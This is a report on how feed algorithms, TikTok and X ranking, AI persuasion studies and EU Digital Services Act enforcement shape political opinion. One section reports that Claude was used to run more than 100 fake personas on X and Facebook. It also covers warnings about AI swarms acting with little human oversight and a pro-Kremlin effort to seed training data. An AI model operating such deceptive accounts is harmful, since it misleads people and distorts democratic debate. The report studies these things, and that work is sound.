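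Russia's role is still disputed. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported that TikTok told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated Russian campaign for Georgescu (Dima, 2026, *Comisia Europeană*). Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun and became president in 2025, replied that the committee had given only part of TikTok's answer.

In November 2026, Dan said that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence* lists the three reasons he gave: hidden funding, unlabelled advertising and the manipulation of platforms. Dan maintained that there was compelling evidence of Russian interference, but he had not yet published the official report he had promised on it.

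AUR presented its report on the annulment that month. The president's office replied that the report contained no new legal arguments (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). The European Court of Human Rights had declared Georgescu's complaint inadmissible, but that decision does not establish what happened on TikTok. In January 2026, the European Commission was still collecting evidence in its case against TikTok.

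The campaign's effect on the result is the hardest part to establish. The court inferred from the campaign's funding, labelling and promotion that it had distorted the vote, and Dobrescu's summary includes no estimate of how many votes it changed. In Turkey, outsiders could use the archive of deleted tweets to see what had put a keyword on the list. Nobody seems to have published similar evidence for TikTok, such as how many people would have seen Georgescu's videos without the paid promotion and the fake comments. Some of his popularity may have been real, and visible popularity may then have attracted more, as it did for the songs.

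### Accounts run by AI agents

The Turkish operators could post nonsense because they only had to inflate a program's count of posts. With a language model, operators of fake accounts can also produce posts that people will read and answer.

In April 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that an operation selling political influence had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote comments and decided when an account should like, share or comment on a real user's post. The fake accounts reached tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

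The same month, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it, so these accounts, though automated, had little autonomy.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of more capable systems called malicious AI swarms. It defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. The operation that Anthropic described had some of these features, but it is unclear how closely people supervised it.

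Most of the harms the article describes are predictions. Swarms could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, harass journalists until they withdraw from public life, or spread doubt about election officials. Schroeder and colleagues call these "conditional claims" and say much depends on how platforms are designed. They say one related tactic already appears to be in use. A pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, probably so that companies will collect them as training data for language models.

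The results of an older operation are a reason for caution about the predictions. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human-run Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans. Schroeder and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. That is plausible, but producing posts more cheaply does not by itself put them in front of more people. A swarm would still need to get past the platform's filters and rank well.

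### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from one-to-one conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

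| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

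AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at spotting false ones.

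In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

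These results are strong evidence that AI can persuade people who sit through a conversation, but weaker evidence about how well fake accounts persuade people on social media. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and few people would spend 14 minutes debating a stranger's account without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. They add that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

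## What experiments show about feeds and political opinion

Feed algorithms change which political posts people see. To test whether they also change what people think, researchers have randomly given some users a different feed and later compared their survey answers with those of other users. Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on the political views of Facebook, Instagram or X users. Turning it on made some X users more conservative on current issues, and making hostile posts less prominent made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party.

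### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithmic one.

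People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw fewer slurs and less uncivil content, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far apart people were on political issues, how much they knew about politics, or their affective polarization. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

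A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects could cancel out. For example, seeing fewer insults might make people less hostile, while seeing more untrustworthy news might make them more hostile. Other experiments in the same project changed one thing at a time. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, showing people less content from like-minded sources did not change their political attitudes, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts.

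The result is discouraging for people who hoped a chronological feed would reduce polarization. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, had suggested such a feed to improve the site. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the election* concludes that chronological feeds may not improve social media. This claim is narrower than saying ranking has no effect, because a company could rank posts in many other ways.

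### Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for part of that time its comparison group had an algorithm designed to limit such claims more than usual. The published study of the experiment did not mention the changes.

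Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used other Meta data, covering views of more than a thousand news outlets, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% after the election.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59 in an algorithmic feed of the same length. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of such posts throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78:

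*59 ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 78*

The algorithm's advantage would then shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election, or larger, because a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect. Bagchi and colleagues also defined "untrustworthy" differently from the original study, using ratings of news outlets rather than counting posts by users with two or more reports against them.

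This is a strong reason to doubt that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation as well as the study suggested. It is a weaker reason to doubt the finding on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues had no data on what people thought. They argue only that other results might also change if someone repeated the experiment with the normal algorithm. That is possible, since switching people away from a cautious algorithm may make less difference than switching them away from the normal one.

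Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* later published a letter from them and an editorial on the dispute, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

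### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

Nearly all the Facebook and Instagram users had presumably seen algorithmic feeds for years before the experiment, so it could show what happens when people lose the algorithm, but not when they first get it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on X in the summer of 2023.

They did not need the company's help, because X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they normally used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers then assigned everyone to one of the two feeds at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey:

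| Usual feed | Assigned feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 |

Among people who usually had the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who usually had the algorithmic feed shows the effect of turning it off.

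| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
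| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. (Some differences do not match the percentages exactly because of rounding.)

A survey with many questions will produce some apparent effects by chance. To reduce this risk, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current political news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle to being more conservative than about 55% of people.

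Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, also in a conservative direction. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so the data are hard to reconcile with a full reversal of 0.12. This comparison had three times as many participants as the other one, so a small sample does not explain the missing effect.

Neither switch significantly changed people's partisanship or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. People who turned the algorithm on did become more conservative on some issues. Most of this shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

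### People who ignored their assigned feed

Some participants did not stick to the feed they had agreed to use. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension.

The results above are intention-to-treat effects, meaning that they compare people by the feed the researchers assigned, whether or not they used it. In a simple case:

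*intention-to-treat effect = effect of using the algorithm × difference in use between the groups*

Suppose using the algorithm shifts an opinion by 5 points, and 90% of each group follows its instructions to use or avoid it. Then 90% of one group and 10% of the other use the algorithm, a difference of 80 percentage points, so the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points (5 × 0.80).

An intention-to-treat comparison keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed instructions. It usually gives an estimate that is slightly too low, but comparing only the people who followed instructions would undo the randomization. If people who disliked the algorithm's political posts went back to their old feed, the remaining users would be the ones most open to those posts, and the algorithm would look more persuasive than it was.

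Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who followed instructions, and the results were very similar. This estimate depends on participants' own reports of whether they complied, which are imperfect because the researchers had offered $2.50 for using the assigned feed and completing the final survey. The intention-to-treat estimates do not use these reports.

### Why turning the algorithm off may not reverse its effect

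The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's effect on whom people follow. For example, a user might turn on the algorithmic feed, see a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and follow him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, his posts will still appear there.

To see what X's algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. A language model labelled the posts, and the researchers checked its labels against people's judgements.

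| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds contained more liberal than conservative posts, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But the algorithm increased the share of conservative posts more than it increased the share of liberal posts, and it more than halved the share of posts from news organisations.

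People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. About 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

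This is good evidence that the algorithm's effects can outlast its use. However, only 599 people supplied their feeds at the end of the study, and most of them had probably started on the algorithmic feed. The experiment also compared people who had chosen different feeds, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so the groups may have reacted differently for reasons unrelated to the accounts they followed.

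People who usually used the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, used X more often and relied on it more for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. That desire might lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react more strongly to an algorithmic one.

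A better test would start with people who have never used the algorithm, turn it on for a random half, and later turn it off for a random half of those. If turning it off left their opinions unchanged and they kept following the new accounts, the explanation would be much more convincing.

### Why the shift was towards conservatives

The experiment does not show why X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that ranking posts for engagement may have caused the shift without any political goal.

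The data fit this explanation, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. But they would also fit an algorithm that favoured both popular posts and conservative ones. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump.

If engagement is the cause, the same algorithm could push opinion to the left in a country where left-wing posts get more reactions. The results also apply only to active American users in the summer of 2023. X could have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without the researchers knowing, a problem that also affected the Facebook study.

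### Moving hostile posts

Researchers can also study a feed by changing how much of one kind of post people see and leaving most of the feed alone. Earlier experiments showed people more posts from the other political side, and some found that this reduced polarization while others found an increase. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) focused instead on what political posts expressed.

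Researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and had at least some politics in their feeds, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's algorithmic feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices or violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

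After three days, the extension began moving hostile posts far down the feed for some people. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their own political leanings. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were left unchanged. The day after the study ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts, compared with the control group | Warmth towards the other party |
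|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Most participants said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. This helps convey the size, but a long-term trend reflects lasting changes, while the researchers measured these effects after one week and did not check whether they persisted. People shown fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while using X, but not in the survey afterwards, so at least some of the emotional effects seem to have been brief.

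The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be anywhere from near zero to about twice the estimate. For the same reason, the similar results do not show that adding a few hostile posts has the same effect as removing nearly all of them. The study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), rounds both effects to two points.

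The changes had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked or reposted posts. A company might therefore be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, though a larger study might detect a small loss.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, tested a simpler change (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American partisans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, as larger platforms do; one was chronological; and one gave less weight to posts by politically extreme users.

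According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement-based feed amplified toxic political posts, as well as emotional and moralising posts about opposing groups. The redesigned feed reduced this amplification without making the platform less enjoyable.

The Bluesky researchers were especially interested in what users believe about other people. If a feed is full of furious partisans, users may conclude that most people on the other side are furious, without changing their own opinions. Surveys that ask people only about their own views would not detect this influence.

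### Why the results differ

The main results look inconsistent at first:

| Study | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 7 weeks | Policy and news views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; none detected on affective polarization |
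| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |

The results of the two studies that turned the algorithm off are consistent. People may keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, which could explain both results, but nobody has tested this explanation on Facebook or Instagram.

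Experiments in which people stop using Facebook altogether are also consistent with it. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarization. Another, in 2020, reduced reported support for Trump, though the effect did not meet the standard its researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook removes posts from followed accounts, which a chronological feed still shows. But it also removes everything else on the site and frees up time, so these experiments cannot show which change mattered.

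Hostile posts affected people's feelings towards the other party in one experiment on X, but switching the whole algorithm on or off did not in another. This is probably because a chronological feed still contains many hostile posts. Judging by the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected in 2023, choosing that feed would cut the hostile share of political posts only from 46% to 38%, or by about 17%, whereas Piccardi and colleagues reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91% in the first experiment.

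If the effect on warmth were proportional to the reduction, the smaller change would produce:

*2.1 degrees × 17 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.4 degrees*

An effect that small would be very hard to detect, so the results need not conflict. The calculation is rough, because the two studies defined hostility differently and the effect may not be proportional.

The results also depend on which survey questions researchers ask. People often keep their party loyalty for decades, but they may not have a firm opinion about a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader. A few weeks of seeing different posts is more likely to change the weaker opinion. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about parties, they would have found no political effect.

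The experiments also took place on different platforms at different times. Facebook in late 2020 had emergency measures against misinformation, while X in 2023 had a new owner and promoted political activists over news organisations. There are too few experiments to tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the platform, the year or the design.

### Why the experiments cannot measure effects on a whole society

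All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they measure how a person's feed affects that person and miss any effect the algorithm has on everyone at once.

One such effect is on what people write. A politician who learns that angry posts reach more people may write more of them. If researchers then move a few thousand users to a chronological feed, the politician still writes for the millions who have the algorithmic feed, and the users who were moved still see the angry posts. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not capture such effects.

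As an example with invented numbers, suppose that reading an algorithmic feed makes people 1 degree colder towards the other party. Suppose the algorithm also encourages angrier posts, which make everyone on the platform another 4 degrees colder, whichever feed they use.

| Situation | Change in warmth with an algorithmic feed | Change in warmth with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone has the algorithm | −5 degrees | −4 degrees |
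| Nobody has the algorithm | Not applicable | 0 |

An experiment run today would compare −5 with −4 and find an effect of 1 degree, but abolishing the algorithm would make people 5 degrees warmer. The experiment could also overstate the effect on society if other users responded to the angry posts with friendlier ones.

Participants can also influence people outside their group. If someone with an algorithmic feed repeats an argument to a friend with a chronological one, the argument may change both their minds. The difference between the groups would then be smaller than the algorithm's real effect.

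The algorithm may also influence people who don't use the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, tells Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults use X, but journalists and politicians carry its debates into newspapers, parliaments and other networks. If every user shifted by 0.12 standard deviations and nobody else shifted, the average for all American adults would move by about 0.025 standard deviations (0.12 × 0.21). That figure is probably too high for the direct effect, since occasional users see fewer posts than the active users in the study. But it leaves out any influence on non-users, which could be larger or smaller than the direct effect.

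Another difficulty is that the experiments lasted between one week and three months, while many people have used algorithmic feeds for a decade or more. Small effects might add up as people follow more of the accounts the algorithm recommends, or they might fade. No experiment has kept people on different feeds long enough to show which happens.

A platform could answer some of these questions by changing the feed for whole communities instead of scattered individuals. It could divide users into groups that mostly follow and write for each other, then give a random half of the groups a chronological feed for a year. People in those groups would have little reason to write for the algorithm. Researchers could compare what people wrote as well as what they thought. The New York Stock Exchange made a similar comparison possible in 2003 when it introduced automated quotes for some stocks before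 others.

Even this would not show the full effect on a country, because national politicians and celebrities have followers in every group and would keep writing for the users who still had the algorithm. It would also need far more cooperation than the experiments on X, which researchers ran without the company's help.

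## Human control over recommendation systems

People at a social media company choose what the feed should favour, and a program applies their choices to every user. Nobody approves individual rankings, because there are far too many. X reports about 115 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's log of its enforcement actions. If each of them opened the "For You" feed once and got 35 posts, X's system would make about 4 billion selections. A person checking one selection per second would need nearly 130 years.

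| Who | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and senior managers | The goal, and which side effects to accept | Meta's emergency changes around the 2020 election |
| Engineers | The models, the weights and how to test a change | X's weight of 5 on a reply |
| Moderators and other staff | Which posts to remove, demote or promote | X's staff keeping a topic off the trending list |
| Users | Whom to follow and which settings to use | Tapping "Not interested" |
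| Regulators | What the company must disclose, assess or change | The EU's fine on X in 2025 |

Engineers usually test a change on a small random group of users and compare their activity with everyone else's. Managers then decide whether to launch the change.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations between friends and relatives. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published details of the ranking formula from internal documents that Frances Haugen had leaked. In an early version, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30.

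Arguments also produce substantial comments. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were writing more divisive posts because such posts now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. A company test on a few users, like the academic experiments on feeds, would probably have missed this change in what people write.

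Facebook's staff found some remedies. In 2020 the company stopped favouring political and health posts that its model predicted people would reshare in long chains. The Wall Street Journal quoted a leaked internal memo suggesting that Zuckerberg would not extend this change to other topics if it reduced interactions too much. The Washington Post, using the same leak, reported that Facebook had once counted an angry emoji as five likes but cut its value to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

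The new goal is certain because Zuckerberg announced it himself. Facebook accused the Journal of misrepresenting the documents but did not claim they were fake. The documents are good evidence of what staff found and told their managers, but weaker evidence that the change made politics nastier, because a party may have had other reasons to post more attacks.

### Promoting chosen accounts and videos

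In February 2023, many Twitter users found their algorithmic feeds full of posts by Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous October. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that Musk was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own. About 80 engineers then worked on the problem, and the system began multiplying the ranking scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Platformer relied on unnamed sources and internal messages.

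Musk joked about the flood of posts and promised adjustments to the algorithm. A few days later he denied that Twitter had boosted him above normal levels and said a bug had made replies too prominent. Users could see the flood for themselves, but the multiplier and the reason for it come from Platformer's reporting. The code Twitter published the following month labelled posts by Musk. An engineer said the label was only used to collect statistics, and the company deleted it.

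TikTok staff could push a chosen video into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views, a practice they called heating. Forbes revealed the practice in January 2023, citing internal documents and six current and former employees. TikTok confirmed that it promotes some videos and said it did so to add variety and introduce celebrities and new creators. It did not label these videos for viewers.

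The scale of heating is less certain. According to one internal document, heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views, while TikTok said promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in its feeds. Both figures could be true if the first counts views and the second counts videos. A heated video would then get at least 500 times as many views as the average video (1% ÷ 0.002%).

Forbes's documents and sources also described employees heating their own accounts or those of people close to them, against company policy. One such account received more than three million views. TikTok did not confirm those cases. Because heating overrides the ranking formula, a company that wants to prevent favouritism has to control staff access to heating as well as the formula.

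### The transfer of TikTok's American feed

A 2024 US law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the American business or face a ban. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX own 15% each, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. According to the venture's announcement, it will retrain, test and update the recommendation system on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. The venture also decides what content to allow.

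Retraining could change the feed even if the formula stays the same, because the model would learn from a different group of people. The new owners can also choose new goals.

ByteDance's remaining role is less clear. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that the deal would include a licence to use the algorithm, but the companies have not published the licence. Reports that ByteDance would still receive about half of the American profits relied on unnamed sources. The 2024 law forbids the two sides to cooperate in operating a recommendation algorithm. To check whether they comply, outsiders would need to know who may change the code.

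Within days, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration, and California's governor announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users could not tell from a lack of views alone whether a video had been suppressed or affected by the failure. The joint venture promised outside audits of its privacy and cybersecurity, but these would not settle a dispute about how videos are ranked.

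### What users can change

The main law on user control is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. If a platform offers a choice of settings, users must be able to change them easily from the feed itself.

The law firm Freshfields reads Article 27 as allowing companies to withhold the weights and some of the criteria. On that reading, a company could comply by explaining that it relies mainly on likes and viewing time. The weights X has published are incomplete but go well beyond this.

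Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed is one way to comply. TikTok instead offers a feed of videos popular locally and worldwide. CURIA's *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025) records that Amazon asked the EU's General Court to exempt its shop from this duty and lost.

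An option has little effect if few people find it or keep using it. Most participants in the 2023 experiment on X normally used the default, algorithmic feed. Guidelines from the EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB, 2025) advise companies to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of an unprofiled feed, after a digital rights group complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back. Meta said it would appeal.

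DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* concludes that platforms did more to explain their systems than to let users control them. A 2022 study of YouTube's feedback buttons by the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, supports this. Among more than 20,000 volunteers, it compared those whose button clicks reached YouTube with a control group whose clicks did nothing. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

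The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, raised a similar complaint about TikTok in November 2026. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports the Commission's view that TikTok's system puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something. In a system like that, someone with an eating disorder who taps "Not interested" on a weight-loss video but watches the next three to the end will get more of them.

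### Risk assessments, audits and data

Article 34 of the DSA also requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must examine illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate and people's health, and they must consider the design of the recommender. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the algorithm.

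The company writes this assessment itself, so it can identify a risk and do little about it. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act by failing to tackle scam ads* (2026), the Commission found that the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports.

Article 37 also requires a yearly outside audit of the company's compliance with the DSA. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who must be independent and must not have sold it certain other services in the previous year. If the auditor finds a problem, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else. It is easier to check whether a company offers a required setting than whether its measures are "reasonable", because there is no agreement on how much divisive content a reasonable feed would contain.

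Article 40 gives outsiders three kinds of access:

| Who | What they can obtain |
|---|---|
| Regulators | Data needed to check compliance, and an explanation of how the recommender works and how the company tests it |
| Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Non-public data for studying risks to the EU |
| Other qualifying researchers | Data already public on the platform |

Detailed rules for access to non-public data came into force on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Researchers could use this access to measure things they cannot measure with test accounts, such as how many people saw a video because it was recommended. They still need the platform's help for many experiments, because a right to data does not let them change how the platform ranks posts.

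### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission usually opens a case, then sends the company preliminary findings, which are accusations the company can answer before any final decision. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. By June 2026 the Commission had issued 13 sets of preliminary findings and planned monthly actions, according to *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026).

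| Company | Main steps so far | Open question about ranking |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine in December 2025 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender |
| TikTok | Preliminary findings on researchers' data access (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026), minors (July 2026) and the "For You" feed (November 2026) | Whether the Commission will confirm its findings and require a redesign |
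| Meta | Preliminary findings on researchers' data access (October 2025), addictive design (July 2026) and scam advertisements (December 2026) | Whether its recommenders lead people into "rabbit holes" of similar content |

The EU fined X for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, not for how it ranks the main feed. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that the decision does describe one way to buy prominence. Subscribers' replies appear higher than other people's, and more expensive subscriptions raise them further.

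In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these faults. dawn.fi's *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen* (2026) reports that X had six months to give qualifying researchers free access to public data and to stop banning them from collecting it automatically. Searches of the advertising archive had taken up to 200 seconds. These changes should make it easier to study what appears on X, but they won't reveal the live model's predictions.

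The case about X's ranking was still open that month. The Commission had extended it in January to cover all of X's recommender systems, including a new one based on Grok, according to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026).

TikTok faces the most direct demand to change its ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed keeps recommending similar videos even when they are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly, give more weight to what users say they want and stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok told Reuters that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

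If TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos, it would no longer treat watching in horror as interest. But if it relied on likes and comments instead, it might repeat Facebook's mistake of 2018, when rewarding active responses also rewarded provocation. Replacing viewing time with users' explicit requests is more promising. Regular tests would help show whether the redesign reduces harmful repetition or just replaces one kind of bad video with another.

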